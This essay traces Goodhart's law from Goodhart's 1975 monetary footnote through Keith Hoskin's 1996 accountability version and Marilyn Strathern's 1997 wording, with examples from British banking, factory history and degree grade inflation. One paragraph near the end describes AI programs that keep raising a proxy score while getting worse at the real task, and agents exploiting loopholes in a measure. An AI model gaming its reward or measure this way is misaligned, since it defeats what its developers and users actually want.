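# Keith Hoskin's 1996 version of Goodhart's law: measures, targets and accountability

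## Goodhart's law in 1975 and what Hoskin changed

In 1996 Keith Hoskin, a scholar of education and accounting, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He called this Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who had made a narrower remark about monetary statistics in 1975. A measure here is a number or grade that shows how something stands, such as the share of a school's pupils who pass an exam. A target is a value of the measure that someone has to reach, such as a pass rate of 80 per cent. Under Hoskin's version, once the school has to reach 80 per cent, the pass rate becomes a poorer guide to how well the school teaches. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on his chapter for the wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

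Hoskin worked first on education and its history, then on management accounting. From the 1980s on, he and Richard Macve, an accounting scholar, argued that modern accounting owed much to the written examination and the numerical mark. The 1996 chapter, *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, is part of that work and is about the people whom institutions grade and count.

Hoskin's version appeared when British institutions were grading and counting a great deal. In 1994 Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, had described an "audit explosion" in which formal checking, once mainly a matter of company finance, had spread to hospitals, schools, universities and other public services. According to The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), the word "accountability" grew more common in print from about 1965 and rose faster and faster after 1985,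 when use of "performance indicators" also rose sharply. Word counts are weak evidence of what institutions did, though the dates fit Power's account.

### The monetary case

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists disagreed about whether a government could steer spending and prices by controlling the quantity of money. The answer depended heavily on the demand for money, which is the amount of cash and bank deposits that people and firms want to hold. If that amount varies in a regular way with incomes, prices and interest rates, a central bank can work out what interest rate will produce a given rate of money growth. The Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether the demand for money followed such a pattern.

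In *The importance of money*, Goodhart and Crockett (1970) surveyed American and British estimates of how strongly money holdings respond to interest rates. They found that holdings did respond, but the size of the response was uncertain. A rise in rates of one tenth, from 4.0 to 4.4 per cent, might accompany a fall in money holdings of £150 million or £1,500 million, depending on the estimate. They called the link "neither particularly strong nor stable". In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) describes the results more favourably, recalling an "econometrically quite stable relationship" for both narrow money (M1, roughly cash and current accounts) and broad money (M3, which adds interest-bearing deposits).

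Since 1939 the authorities had restrained the main British banks almost continuously with direct controls on credit, which Bank officials thought inefficient and less and less effective. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could use interest rates to restrain lending instead. It acted on this finding in 1971 with a reform called Competition and Credit Control, which abolished the ceilings on lending and ended the cartel under which the big banks all paid depositors the same rate, two percentage points below the Bank's own.

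The relation broke down within a couple of years. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974), Hacche fitted equations to data from before the reform and used them to forecast the ten quarters after it. The M3 forecast was too low in nine of the ten quarters, and in eight the error was more than twice the equation's standard error. For M1, only two forecasts missed by that much. Between the third quarter of 1971 and the first of 1974, M1 grew by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent.

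The difference was the rate banks now paid for deposits. Free of the cartel, they bid against one another for large sums and for the first time issued certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for money lodged with a bank) in their own names. They also held down their lending rates to attract borrowers, so the gap between lending and deposit rates shrank. Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, explains that a large British company would usually have both money on deposit and an overdraft that it had not fully drawn. It could pay a bill from either, and the narrower the gap between the rates, the less it cost to borrow and leave the deposit alone. Lending and deposits both increased, although the company had bought nothing extra. At times the gap turned negative, and favoured customers could profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing the money with another, a trade known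 as the merry-go-round.

Under the cartel, the gap between lending and deposit rates stayed constant for the whole period that the equations covered, so no statistician could have found its effect in the old figures. The effect appeared only when the Bank, relying partly on those equations, ended the cartel.

It is harder to say how much of the surge was artificial. In the first half of the 1973–74 financial year M3 rose by £3.7 billion, an annual rate of almost 30 per cent and £1 billion more than officials had forecast. An internal study attributed perhaps a third of the forecasting error to the merry-go-round and suggested that underlying credit had also grown faster than expected. Some outside economists blamed an excess supply of money, which would mean that the public was holding more than it wanted and that the demand equations were still sound. Hacche replied that such an excess should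 also have appeared in M1, and it had not. His reply seems a good one, at least as far as the equations are concerned, and Goodhart's explanation also relies heavily on competition for deposits.

Goodhart had foreseen part of this. In February 1971 he warned colleagues that M3 would mislead them after the reform, because funds would move into it for reasons that mattered little to the economy, and he advised them to watch M1. The paper that the Bank sent to the Treasury included only a weaker version of this advice. He admits he did not foresee that the banks would squeeze their own margins.

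Equations for the demand for money became unreliable in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, not only in Britain. Goodhart noticed that the worst failure almost always involved whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen to follow. He based a footnote on this in a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. The paper, which reappeared as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, is mostly about the "troublesome and at times unhappy" experience of running the new system. The footnote stated Goodhart's original law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure for control. In a later account that a central banking blog posted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on "some limited empirical observation" and no deeper analysis.

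His two recollections differ on a point relevant to Hoskin. In the 1997 memoir, the worst breakdown affects the central bank's "preferred monetary indicator", while in the later account it affects the chosen monetary target. The first description fits Britain in 1972 and 1973 better. Officials watched and forecast M3, but no bank had to bring it to a particular figure. Even West Germany, the first country to publish a monetary target, did so only in late 1974.

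### From a regularity to a measure

Set side by side, the sentences of 1975 and 1996 have the same three parts, and Hoskin altered each of them.

| | Goodhart, 1975 | Hoskin, 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | "any observed statistical regularity" | "every measure" |
| What sets it off | "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" | it "becomes a target" |
| What follows | it "will tend to collapse" | it "becomes a bad measure" |

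A regularity connects at least two quantities, here money on one side and incomes and interest rates on the other, while a measure is a single number together with whatever it is supposed to report. A measure could be called good so long as there is a regularity between the number and the thing it reports, but this does not fit the monetary case very well. M3 remained a correct measure of broad money throughout, and it was the equation for predicting M3 that failed. Nor did everyone conclude that M3 had become a bad guide to the economy. Its surge came before the great inflation of the mid-1970s and its slowdown came before inflation fell back, and Goodhart reports that nearly all British monetarists (economists who put the money supply at the centre of policy) became more convinced that broad money was the figure to watch. The episode behind the original law is therefore at best a doubtful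 instance of Hoskin's version.

The move from control to targets adds a person who has to answer for the number. A central bank can influence the quantity of money by changing interest rates, and depositors will respond to those rates without knowing or caring how fast officials want M3 to grow. The firms on the merry-go-round were seeking profit. A head teacher with a target for exam passes, by contrast, knows the figure and has a reason to reach it by any available means, including gaming, which means raising the measured value without improving what it was meant to measure.

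Goodhart himself later moved partly towards this view. He compares his law with the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas's argument that a change of policy alters the behaviour on which past statistics rest. People under a new system of control, Goodhart says, usually have an incentive to change their behaviour to meet the target. He thinks the Lucas critique leaves out the authorities' own incentives. Those who set a target also want to be seen to meet it, and may ignore manipulation they notice among those they regulate. Both points apply to a school inspectorate at least as well as to a central bank.

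In 1975 Goodhart described a tendency, and the evidence justified that caution, since the relation for M1 came through the same upheaval more or less intact. Hoskin wrote "every", so a single measure that served as a target and stayed good would refute his version, while Goodhart's allows for a number of exceptions. Goodhart also made his own law stricter when he restated it in the memoir, where he dropped the "tend" and wrote that the regularity "will collapse".

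Hoskin's largest change was to apply the law to judging people. Goodhart was concerned with prediction, where a forecaster whose equation fails soon finds out because the next quarter's figures differ from the forecast. When people are judged by a measure, there may be no later figure to check it against. A pass rate can rise because teachers have drilled their pupils in old papers or because the pupils understand more, and the rate alone doesn't show which. Anyone who relies on it may reward the wrong schools for years.

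None of the mechanisms of 1971 to 1973 apply to schools and hospitals, which have no cartel to dissolve and no deposit rates to bid up. Hoskin therefore needed a different cause for his general law, and he found it in accountability, the modern duty to meet standards set in advance.

### Was Hoskin first?

Hoskin wrote that the law was "becoming recognized as one of the overriding laws of our times", which reads like a report of what people around him were already saying rather than the announcement of a discovery.

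The idea was certainly older. In 1976 the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote that achievement tests may be valuable indicators of how a school is doing under normal teaching, but that "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", they lose that value and also distort the teaching. This is much closer to Hoskin's version than anything in Goodhart's paper, because it describes people under assessment and a measure that loses information when it becomes a goal. Campbell also made a general statement, now called Campbell's law, which has versions going back to 1969. He argued that the more decision-makers use a quantitative social indicator, the more open it is to corruption and the more it corrupts the process it monitors. Hoskin's sentence leaves out both this matter of degree and the damage to the activity being measured.

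There is less evidence for the early use of Goodhart's name. McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge scientist's web page on the law, cites an entry in the 1990–91 edition of *Pears Cyclopaedia*, a British household reference book. General readers could therefore look the law up some years before Hoskin wrote, but the entry still presented it as a law about finance and explained it by the ease with which financial institutions devise new kinds of asset. Goodhart recalls that social scientists, mainly in Britain, took his remark seriously and used it widely, but he gives no dates and names Hoskin's chapter as an example.

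A newspaper article published soon after Hoskin's chapter gives some idea of how Goodhart's law was being discussed at the time. In September 1997 the journalist Kellner (1997), in *Hit-and-miss affair*, warned the new Labour government against its plans for school targets, including one that 80 per cent of 11-year-olds should reach the expected level in English by 2002. The same national tests would have to assess pupils, show how much each school had added, and track both school and national targets. Kellner wrote that trained economists would cite Goodhart's law, by which he meant that good economic indicators "tended to misbehave" once governments adopted them as policy targets. He does not mention Hoskin, and his word "tended" keeps Goodhart's qualification.

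His main example also differs from Goodhart's. It is the Thatcher government's policy after 1979, when ministers did make the money supply their chief target and, in Kellner's account, thereby changed its relation to the rest of the economy. "Target" would have been the natural word for anyone who had lived through that episode, which may be how it got into the law. An article from 1997 cannot prove what people were saying in 1995, but it suggests that a British writer could easily have moved from monetary targets to school targets without Hoskin's help.

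No one has found a British text from before 1996 that states Goodhart's law in terms of measures and targets, either in the writing on performance indicators or elsewhere. One may well exist, given how Hoskin introduces the law. For now, Campbell has the earlier claim to the idea, and Hoskin's sentence is the earliest known to put it under Goodhart's name.

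## Why Hoskin blamed accountability

Hoskin wrote, in the same passage that stated his law, that it seems inescapable because it is "the inevitable corollary of that invention of modernity: accountability". If he is right, the law holds wherever accountability exists, and there must have been a time before accountability, since it is an invention. He therefore needed to explain how accountability spoils a measure and to trace where accountability came from.

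### Responsibility and accountability

Hoskin used "responsibility" for the older and narrower idea of having to answer for defined duties and for things placed in one's charge. For example, the steward of a medieval estate showed his lord at the end of the year how much grain had come in and where it had gone. If the figures matched what was in the barn, he had met his responsibility.

Accountability adds a standard set before the work begins. It specifies people's duties and how to judge their performance, using "standards and targets of performance". People answer for their "future potential" as well as for what they have done. The institution compares their reports with its plans and forecasts, so this year's result helps determine what it will expect next year. An accountable steward would begin the year with a target yield per acre. If he missed it, he would have failed even if his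 books were honest and all the grain was accounted for.

Accountability also affects how people see themselves, though this effect is harder to describe precisely. Hoskin and Macve (2000), in *Knowing More as Knowing Less?*, describe a step beyond holding someone responsible, in which accounting norms identify the person as responsible or not. Unlike a shortfall of grain in the barn, a low mark describes the pupil himself, and he may still see it as part of who he is when he takes the next examination.

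### How accountability spoils a measure

Hoskin stated the first and last claims in this argument, that accountability prescribes in advance how to judge performance and that Goodhart's law follows from it. The steps in between come from Strathern's summary of his chapter and from his work with Macve, and the last of these intermediate steps is a reconstruction.

In the earlier example, a school has to reach a pass rate of 80 per cent. Suppose its rate was 74 per cent last summer, and the teachers know in September that inspectors will judge them by next summer's pass rate. This already meets Hoskin's definition of accountability.

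The pass rate is now used both to describe performance and to set a standard for it. The actual rate is 74 and the target is 80, and because both are on one scale, the six-point gap looks like a measurement too. Philosophers since David Hume have warned against sliding from "is" to "ought", and Strathern reports that Hoskin found this conflation in modern measures of performance. In her summary, though, the conflation came before accountability and, together with written assessments that examiners could quantify, led to its invention. The order matters for the history but not much for the mechanism, which requires only that one number serve both purposes.

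Next, the teachers use the number to guide their own work. Hoskin and Macve argue that norms and targets have most power when people internalise them, so that they correct themselves without a supervisor. A teacher with a free week in May can spend it on a difficult topic that rarely comes up in the examination or on another practice paper, and the target influences the choice even if nobody mentions it.

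The reconstructed step concerns the effect on the measure itself. A thermometer is informative because the air temperature does not depend on what anyone wants the thermometer to read. The pass rate was once informative in a similar way, because teachers taught as they thought best and the examination measured the result. When they teach with the pass rate in view, it partly reflects their efforts to raise it and is no longer an independent measure of their teaching.

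This argument does not establish Hoskin's version of the law. A measure can lose its independence and still be accurate if the easiest way to raise it is to do the work better. To conclude that the measure becomes bad, we must also assume that people can game it and will do so, and the definition of accountability does not include that assumption. "Inevitable" therefore seems too strong, at least for this form of the argument.

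### Entering people in the books

The chapter's subtitle, "inscribing people into the measurement of objects", sums up the history that Hoskin offered in support. Accountants had written down and valued objects since Roman times, and according to Hoskin and Macve they kept doing so in the same way when they began to write down people as well. In 1819 someone at the Springfield Armory, the US government's musket factory in Massachusetts, used the phrase "system of accountability" to mean the proper care of objects. The word "accountability" came to cover people's responsibility for their own performance only later.

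People had used accounts to judge some individuals before then, since a steward whose books were in order looked honest. But those individuals were already prominent, and they were judged on what they had done with someone else's goods. The new practice was to give each member of a large population, such as a year of students or the workforce of a factory, a figure for their performance.

Hoskin traced that figure to schools and universities rather than to commerce. Double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as both a debit and a credit, had existed since the thirteenth or fourteenth century, yet businesses used it only sporadically until the nineteenth. In *Accounting and the Examination*, Hoskin and Macve (1986) drew an explanation for the delay from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who had argued in *Discipline and Punish* that modern institutions control people less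 by punishing their bodies than by observing and ranking them, until they discipline themselves. A school that regularly examines its pupils builds up a file on each of them. It can then use all the files to work out what is normal and judge each pupil by that norm.

Foucault had concentrated on the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, but Hoskin and Macve thought that the examination gained its modern power only around 1800, when it became written and acquired numerical marks. They also thought that accounting had influenced schools before schools in turn gave accounting a new form. Eighteenth-century schools had begun to keep books on their pupils much as merchants kept books on their customers, and Hoskin and Macve saw the numerical mark as the culmination of this practice.

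In Britain, Cambridge began holding written examinations in the 1760s. Strathern's summary, which the Unintended Consequences blog post *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* reproduces in part, describes a 1792 proposal that examiners mark every answer numerically, so that the best candidate would be "Number One". Anyone can reread a written script later, whereas an oral examination leaves only the examiners' impressions. Examiners can also add up marks over twenty questions, which they cannot do with impressions of who argued better. Strathern concludes that once people could measure human performance, they could set targets for it and aim at them.

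She also reports that someone in Britain first wrote of "the awful idea of accountability" around 1800, but she does not name the writer. "Awful" still commonly meant awe-inspiring then, so the phrase may express solemnity rather than complaint. One phrase is weak evidence that the idea began then, though it fits Hoskin and Macve's observation that "accountability" was a new word in this period. The Springfield example of 1819 shows that people could use the word for years without Hoskin's meaning.

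### From West Point to the factory

Hoskin and Macve turned to the United States to explain how a factory came to mark its workers, because numerical marks at Cambridge do not explain this. They looked at three engineers who had all trained at the Military Academy at West Point.

Sylvanus Thayer took charge of West Point in 1817 and introduced a system of teaching based on French models. Cadets wrote constantly, and instructors examined and graded their work. The academy recorded every aspect of their performance, and they competed for the highest rank. They also studied the new French mathematics and science, so they left with long experience of such a system and the numeracy to run one. Given its French sources, West Point's system seems to have developed in parallel with Cambridge's rather than from it.

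Daniel Tyler was a cadet when Thayer arrived. In 1832 he studied the work at the Springfield Armory, "watch in hand", and established how long each task in making a musket ought to take. He also redesigned production as a series of consecutive steps with as few bottlenecks as possible. The armory put a system based on his study into effect from 1841. The watch matters most to Hoskin's argument because Tyler used it both to measure how long the work took and to set, in the same units, how long it should take. This made a worker's minutes both a record and a standard, and so joined "is" and "ought" at Springfield in 1832.

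The American business historian Alfred Chandler traced modern management to Springfield and the railroads in *The Visible Hand* (1977). He credited Springfield's superintendent, Roswell Lee, and linked the new management to the manufacture of interchangeable parts. Hoskin and Macve agreed with Chandler about the places but credited different people. In their account, Tyler's reform was separate from the technical breakthrough and came from what he had learned as a cadet about watching and grading performance.

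Hoskin and Macve similarly revised Chandler's history of the railroads. George Whistler, who had been at West Point with Tyler, gave the Western Railroad a formal structure run by salaried managers. Chandler dated this to 1841, but Hoskin and Macve found that Whistler had introduced it in 1839, on the railroad's first day of operation. Chandler had credited J. Edgar Thomson with the main changes of 1851 on the Pennsylvania Railroad, but they credited Herman Haupt, another West Point graduate. A manager cannot watch people spread along a railway line, but he can require them to send in figures and compare one division with another.

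Hoskin and Macve quote an 1883 description of the Waltham Watch Company that illustrates the mature system. Each month the superintendent gave every foreman a card listing the number and kind of watches to make. Each day the foreman reported the work done, helped by a bookkeeper who answered to the superintendent rather than to the foreman. The card and the daily report correspond to Hoskin's plan and performance report, combined in one routine. One of the company's founders had got the idea of mass-producing watches from a visit to Springfield. Hoskin and Macve suspect that Springfield's methods of control came with the idea, but they had not worked in the company's archive and call the example tentative.

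In their account, the measures worked. The new regime cut costs and raised productivity, and they think it helped American business overtake British business. This success does not refute Hoskin's version of the law, because a target can raise output and still make the records less trustworthy. But Springfield and the railroads show only that measures of people became targets, not that they became bad measures as a result.

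### The economic historians' objection

The accounting historians Trevor Boyns and John Richard Edwards, in 1996, and Thomas Tyson, in 1998, rejected this story. They argued that Hoskin and Macve had focused too narrowly on the control of labour and so missed most of what early accounting was for. According to Hoskin and Macve, these critics held that large firms in both countries kept elaborate accounts to help with the harder decisions that came with new technology and growth, so West Point was not needed to explain the practice.

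Boyns and Edwards's main case was Dowlais, a family-owned ironworks and one of the largest industrial enterprises of the mid-nineteenth century. In 1855–56 its iron cost about £7 18s a ton to make but sold for an average of over 18 shillings less. G. T. Clark, who had just taken over the management, received reports on what each improvement was worth, including £28,000 a year from making more iron with each ton of coal. By 1859 his general manager was calculating whether it was worth paying £50,000 for another ironworks, partly for its coal. Profits soon improved. Yet Boyns and Edwards found no sign that Dowlais used its costings to monitor individual workers or department managers. They regarded this as a sensible decision, given the cost of such monitoring and the state of the labour market.

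Tyson's evidence came from the American textile mills of the Waltham-Lowell group. In the 1840s one of them, Lawrence Manufacturing, analysed its costs and profits every six months for five mills and nine kinds of cloth. Tyson argued that owners and managers used such figures to make decisions and solve problems. He had already denied in a 1990 paper that West Point had any significant influence on Springfield. That denial challenges Hoskin and Macve more directly than anything in the textile records.

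In their reply of 2000, Hoskin and Macve accept that the accounts were sophisticated but deny that they set standards for people's performance. A ledger that gives the cost of a ton of iron measures the performance of coal and furnaces, not what a given worker or manager ought to achieve. They could therefore welcome each new discovery of advanced British accounts, because better accounting for materials made the lack of any for people more striking. Boulton & Watt, the steam-engine makers, had highly refined standards for engine parts, but an attempt around 1800 to develop comparable ones for labour had no lasting result. For the mills, they quote the Lawrence company's own agent, who showed responsibility in Hoskin's sense in almost pure form. He thought it hardly mattered whether he divided expenses accurately between products, so long as he could show that the money had gone where it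 should.

They also objected that historians can explain any set of accounts, or the lack of one, by assuming that every firm struck the best balance of costs and benefits, which makes the explanation empty. They asked what change in costs would have made it worthwhile for Dowlais to set standards for its workers. They also pointed out that figures for cost and profit are usually very "noisy", which makes them a poor basis for large decisions or for fixing rewards. Some measures are therefore bad before anyone turns them into targets. Hoskin's version leaves little room for this possibility, because in it a measure "becomes" bad when it is made a target.

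The complaint about method is fair, but it also applies to their own explanation. They say that the managers of Dowlais were "trapped in the premodern discourse" and could not yet see human performance in the same scientific terms as a machine's. Their evidence is that the managers did not calculate human performance, but this is equally evidence that the managers made a rational choice not to. Clark's own pay is also awkward for their explanation. In 1858 he proposed that he should receive a commission on sales above 60,000 tons of iron a year, in addition to his salary. This was a numerical standard for one man's performance, fixed in advance. It does not refute them, because it applied to the man at the top and not to a workforce, but it suggests that people could think of such a target without an education like Thayer's.

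Hoskin and Macve have a stronger case when they compare countries. In a later book with Marc Nikitin, Boyns and Edwards themselves found no positive evidence that firms in Britain or France used accounting mainly to control labour before 1880, some forty years after Springfield adopted Tyler's system. West Point's influence is a specific explanation for this gap, and an earlier case with no link to West Point would count against the theory. Hoskin and Macve mention one of the other possible explanations, that British family firms lasted longer and relied more on informal control. They also admit that if they have misread Springfield, the rest of their project is probably "built on sand".

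If the critics are right that firms began to measure their workers when it paid to do so, Hoskin can no longer trace factory measurement back to the examination room, and he loses much of his reason for calling accountability an invention of modernity. His distinction between responsibility and accountability would still hold, because it concerns what an obligation contains, not where it came from. The mechanism would still hold too. A worker whose employer sets time standards simply to save money has the same number to meet as one whose employer learned about grading at West Point, and the same reason to let that number guide the work.

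If the critics are right, the claim that the law is inescapable suffers most, because the law would then describe a recurrent and sometimes expensive nuisance that a competent manager can put right. A manager who keeps accounts because they are useful has a reason to change them when they stop being useful. Hoskin and Macve themselves note that the history of cost accounting is full of managers who changed how they allocated overheads when the old method made a product look unprofitable. In Hoskin's version, accountable people can't detach themselves from the measure so easily, because it has shaped how they see their work and themselves, so a bad measure may last a long time.

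## Strathern's 1997 restatement and how it spread

Universities had helped to invent the grading of people, and by the 1990s national bodies were grading British universities. Strathern (1997), an anthropologist at Cambridge, wrote about this in *'Improving ratings'*. She thought that audit, Power's term for this formal checking, "has a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits".

Long extracts on the Unintended Consequences blog give Strathern's two main examples. Teaching Quality Assessment reviewed each university department's procedures for teaching and examining, rather than what its students knew. The Research Assessment Exercise did rate research itself, but it also gave credit for a good "research culture", on the theory that such a culture produces good research. Strathern compared this to giving examination candidates marks for bringing their pencils. A department could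 improve its paperwork without teaching students anything more, so these measures reflected quality only indirectly even before anyone treated them as targets.

Strathern also objected to the work that assessment creates. In *Missing the target*, a letter to Times Higher Education, she complained that a proposed set of indicators ignored the simple point that "such procedures themselves generate activities". She said universities would pour resources into performing to the targets, and administrators would do work that was neither teaching nor research. Campbell's law includes this damage to the activity itself, but Hoskin's version leaves it out.

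### What she took from Hoskin

Strathern says that she draws freely on Hoskin. She takes from him the history of marking at Cambridge, the conflation of "is" and "ought", and the name "Goodhart's law". The famous sentence, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appears in her article without quotation marks. She follows it with an example about examination grades, and then adds that Hoskin describes "this" as Goodhart's law. She therefore credits him with the idea and its name, but the wording is hers.

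Strathern's account of Goodhart is loose. She says he observed that instruments of monetary control lead people to invent other devices for monetary flexibility. Certificates of deposit would be an example, but she omits the statistical regularity that collapses in Goodhart's law. Her fifteen references include Hoskin's chapter and Power's pamphlet but nothing by Goodhart, so she probably knew his law only through Hoskin.

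Strathern's sentence is weaker than Hoskin's in two ways. First, she dropped the word "every", and her "when" allows exceptions, just as "When it rains, the bus is late" is still a fair remark after one punctual bus on a wet day. Second, she wrote that the measure "ceases to be a good measure", where he wrote that it "becomes a bad measure". A measure that is no longer good may still be usable, like a watch that loses two minutes a day.

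Strathern assumes more than Hoskin in one respect, because a measure can cease to be good only if it was good before. By her own account, the assessments of teaching were hardly good measures to begin with.

The next sentence in the article is more careful, because it treats the loss as a matter of degree and specifies what the measure gets worse at. Strathern wrote that the more people come to expect a 2.1, "the poorer it becomes as a discriminator of individual performances".

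### The upper second-class degree

A 2.1, or upper second, is the second-highest of the four classes of British honours degree. The Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, explains in *Insight brief 14* that larger universities mostly award their own degrees and that no single national system governs the results. A national regulator bases its expectations for school examinations at 16 on a standard cohort, but nothing comparable stops the share of students with a 2.1 from rising year after year.

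Information theory offers a way to put a number on Strathern's point. Suppose an employer asks only whether an applicant got at least a 2.1, and a share *p* of all students did. The average information in the answer, in bits, is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

If half of students reach the grade, knowing whether a student reached it gives 1 bit of information, as much as the result of a fair coin toss. If nine in ten reach it, this falls to about 0.47 bits. The grade also becomes less useful to an employer comparing two applicants picked at random. It separates them half the time when half of students reach it, and 18 per cent of the time when nine in ten do.

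The loss of information is uneven. When nine in ten students reach a 2.1, an employer gains only about 0.15 bits from learning that an applicant has one, because the employer expected it anyway, but 3.3 bits from learning that an applicant missed it. The grade used to distinguish the better half of a year and now mostly identifies the bottom tenth.

A grade can become less useful for distinguishing between students even if nobody has cheated. If teachers had taught better and students had worked harder until nine in ten deserved the grade, it would distinguish between them just as poorly. This makes the example more interesting than the usual stories of cheating.

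But the example is narrower than the sentence it illustrates. A 2.1 certifies that a student has reached a standard, and it also sorts students from one another. If everyone has truly improved, the grade sorts students less well but certifies as well as it ever did, just as a driving test does not become a bad test of driving because more people pass it. Sorting does not always suffer when more people reach a target, either. If the share of students reaching a 2.1 had risen from one in ten to one in two, the information in the grade would have roughly doubled, from 0.47 bits to 1.

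Something similar happened to firsts. According to *Almost 6 in 10 first class degrees 'unexplained', says regulator*, a report on the Politics.co.uk website, 15.7 per cent of students got a first in 2010–11 and 37.9 per cent in 2020–21. By the same formula, the information in whether a student got a first rose from about 0.63 bits to 0.96. These are upper limits, since a carelessly awarded grade may carry almost no information about ability, however evenly it divides the students. Still, a rise in grades can make one boundary between classes more informative even as it makes another less so.

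### How much of the rise is grade inflation?

Strathern's 2.1 did become an expectation. The *New Statesman* (2019) reported that the share of students with a first or a 2.1 had risen from 47 to 79 per cent, and that at 13 universities it was above 90 per cent, the level in the example. In England the share peaked during the pandemic. *Research Professional News* gives 83.7 per cent for 2020–21 and 79.6 per cent a year later. The Office for Students' *Sector-level analysis of degree classifications over time* (2025) gives 77.6 per cent for 2022–23 and 77.2 per cent for 2023–24, the third fall in a row. These figures cover students who live in the UK. The information carried by the 2.1 boundary has recovered a little, from 0.64 bits at the peak to 0.77.

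Everyone agrees that the share rose over the long run, but people disagree about why. The regulator, as it explains in *Regulating student awards*, takes 2010–11 as a baseline and uses a statistical model to estimate how far changes in the students, such as their earlier exam results and choice of subject, account for later changes in grades. It calls the rest "unexplained". The unexplained part was nearly six in ten of all firsts in 2020–21 and, according to a headline that EdCentral reprinted from the regulator, nearly 40 per cent of top grades in 2023–24.

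The "unexplained" remainder contains everything that the model leaves out, including better teaching, so it isn't necessarily undeserved. The regulator's own warnings about public confidence in degrees encourage people to read it that way, but in a 2024 statement carried by FE News, the regulator acknowledged that improved teaching and learning could account for some of the increase.

Liz Morrish, writing on a London School of Economics blog, gives sound teaching as one of several causes. Universities had also widened the range of marks for first-class work, and some had rules for promoting students to a higher class. She adds that a system full of performance indicators had turned students into anxious consumers, whom universities reassured with "roadmaps to success". A student who knows in advance exactly what earns a first is accountable in Hoskin's sense and may well learn more as a result,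 but may also learn mainly how to get a first.

The rules for combining marks also affect degree results. The higher education website Wonkhe compared the regulations of more than 150 British universities and found that identical marks could produce different classes of degree at different universities. A university can therefore award more 2.1s by changing its formula, even if students' work is no better and examiners are no more lenient. Wonkhe is reluctant to call the more generous formulas inflation, because they reflect different ideas of what a degree is for, such as whether it should record a student's average or the level finally reached. The regulator has acted against a couple of these formulas.

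New Statesman took the harsher view, pointing out that record grades suited ministers who wanted to boast about British universities, managers who wanted to justify their pay, and students. That is a motive for inflation, though the same people would also have welcomed real improvement. On this evidence, some of the rise is probably inflation, but the size of the unexplained remainder does not show how much, nor does a fall in it show that standards have recovered.

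The regulator has also created a new measure by publishing the unexplained share for each university, and it uses such analysis to decide where to focus its attention. A university that wants to avoid this now has a reason to hold down its top grades, whether or not its students have earned them. No one has shown that this caused the recent falls, and the end of pandemic arrangements is a simpler explanation. But Strathern described this kind of audit, which begins with students' grades and extends to institutions.

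### The sentence without Hoskin

The first people to pass on Strathern's sentence were fairly careful about its origin. McIntyre, whose Cambridge web page dates from 2000, writes that Strathern, "following Hoskin", restated the law "more succinctly and more generally", and he recommends Hoskin's chapter for its history of accountability. The extra generality was Hoskin's contribution, as anyone who followed McIntyre's references would have found. McIntyre also compares the law with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it. This comparison leaves out the target. Hoskin and Strathern held that requiring a certain number of exam passes spoils the count, not that counting them does.

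Anthropologists took up Strathern's larger subject, which they call audit culture. In 2000 Strathern edited *Audit Cultures*, in which twelve social anthropologists studied accountability in places as different as universities and the International Monetary Fund. Shore and Wright (2015), in *Audit Culture Revisited*, use the term for settings where the principles and techniques of financial accounting have come to organise social life. They take from Power the point that "indicators become targets" as institutions reshape themselves to suit how others measure them.

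Shore and Wright also adopt Hoskin and Macve's history of West Point and extend it to the Ford Motor Company after the Second World War. Ford gave each section manager targets, and sections competed until some supervisors cared only about output, even if they had to subvert quality control. Hoskin influenced this work more through his history than through the wording of his law.

Scholars of public administration have made more use of the law itself. In *Goodhart's Law and the Gaming of UK Public Spending Numbers*, Hood and Piotrowska attribute the sentence precisely, to "Marilyn Strathern (following Hoskin, 1996)". But they misquote Goodhart as saying that a regularity "will start to collapse", where he had written "tend", and so turn a tendency into a prediction.

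They also explain the law by a different mechanism. When officials gain by reporting more or less spending in some category, the reported figure diverges from the true one and is no longer comparable with figures from before the incentive. This explains creative bookkeeping well, but it does not cover Strathern's own example, in which every 2.1 may be accurate and the grade still distinguishes less well between students.

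The Unintended Consequences post quotes the passage in which Strathern names Hoskin, but leaves out the sentence containing his name. It also omits the "2.1", which turns a remark about one grade into a remark about examination performance in general. The post presents the famous sentence as Strathern's summary of Goodhart. Some reference works present it as Goodhart's own formulation of the law, and others treat it as Strathern's quotation from Hoskin. Goodhart has remarked that it feels odd to have a reputation "largely based on a minor footnote", but the footnote does not contain the sentence for which many people now know him.

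In British universities, the idea now circulates without attribution. *When university metrics backfire* (2026), published by the higher education think tank HEPI, reports research on how academics and managers respond to performance pressure. Academics choose topics and manage their publication lists to suit the journals that count, and both groups work on the indicators of teaching and student satisfaction. Some do so to survive and others to improve their institution's position, but in either case "the metric becomes the target". The assessments have changed since 1997, but the behaviour resembles what Strathern described.

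AI researchers apply Goodhart's law to a problem that can arise without anyone being accountable. They often train a program to maximise a score that stands in for what they want, and past a certain point the score may keep rising while the program gets worse at the task. As Unintended Consequences summarises it, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's paper *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure and a goal can diverge. Choosing whatever scores highest also selects for luck and error. A relation that held over the usual range may fail at extremes. An intervention may break the link between the measure and the goal, and people with goals of their own may exploit a loophole. Only the last requires anyone to game the measure. None of the four depends on the duty to meet standards that Hoskin thought made the law inevitable, so if they are all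 cases of one law, accountability can be at most one of its causes.

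## Does every measure that becomes a target go bad?

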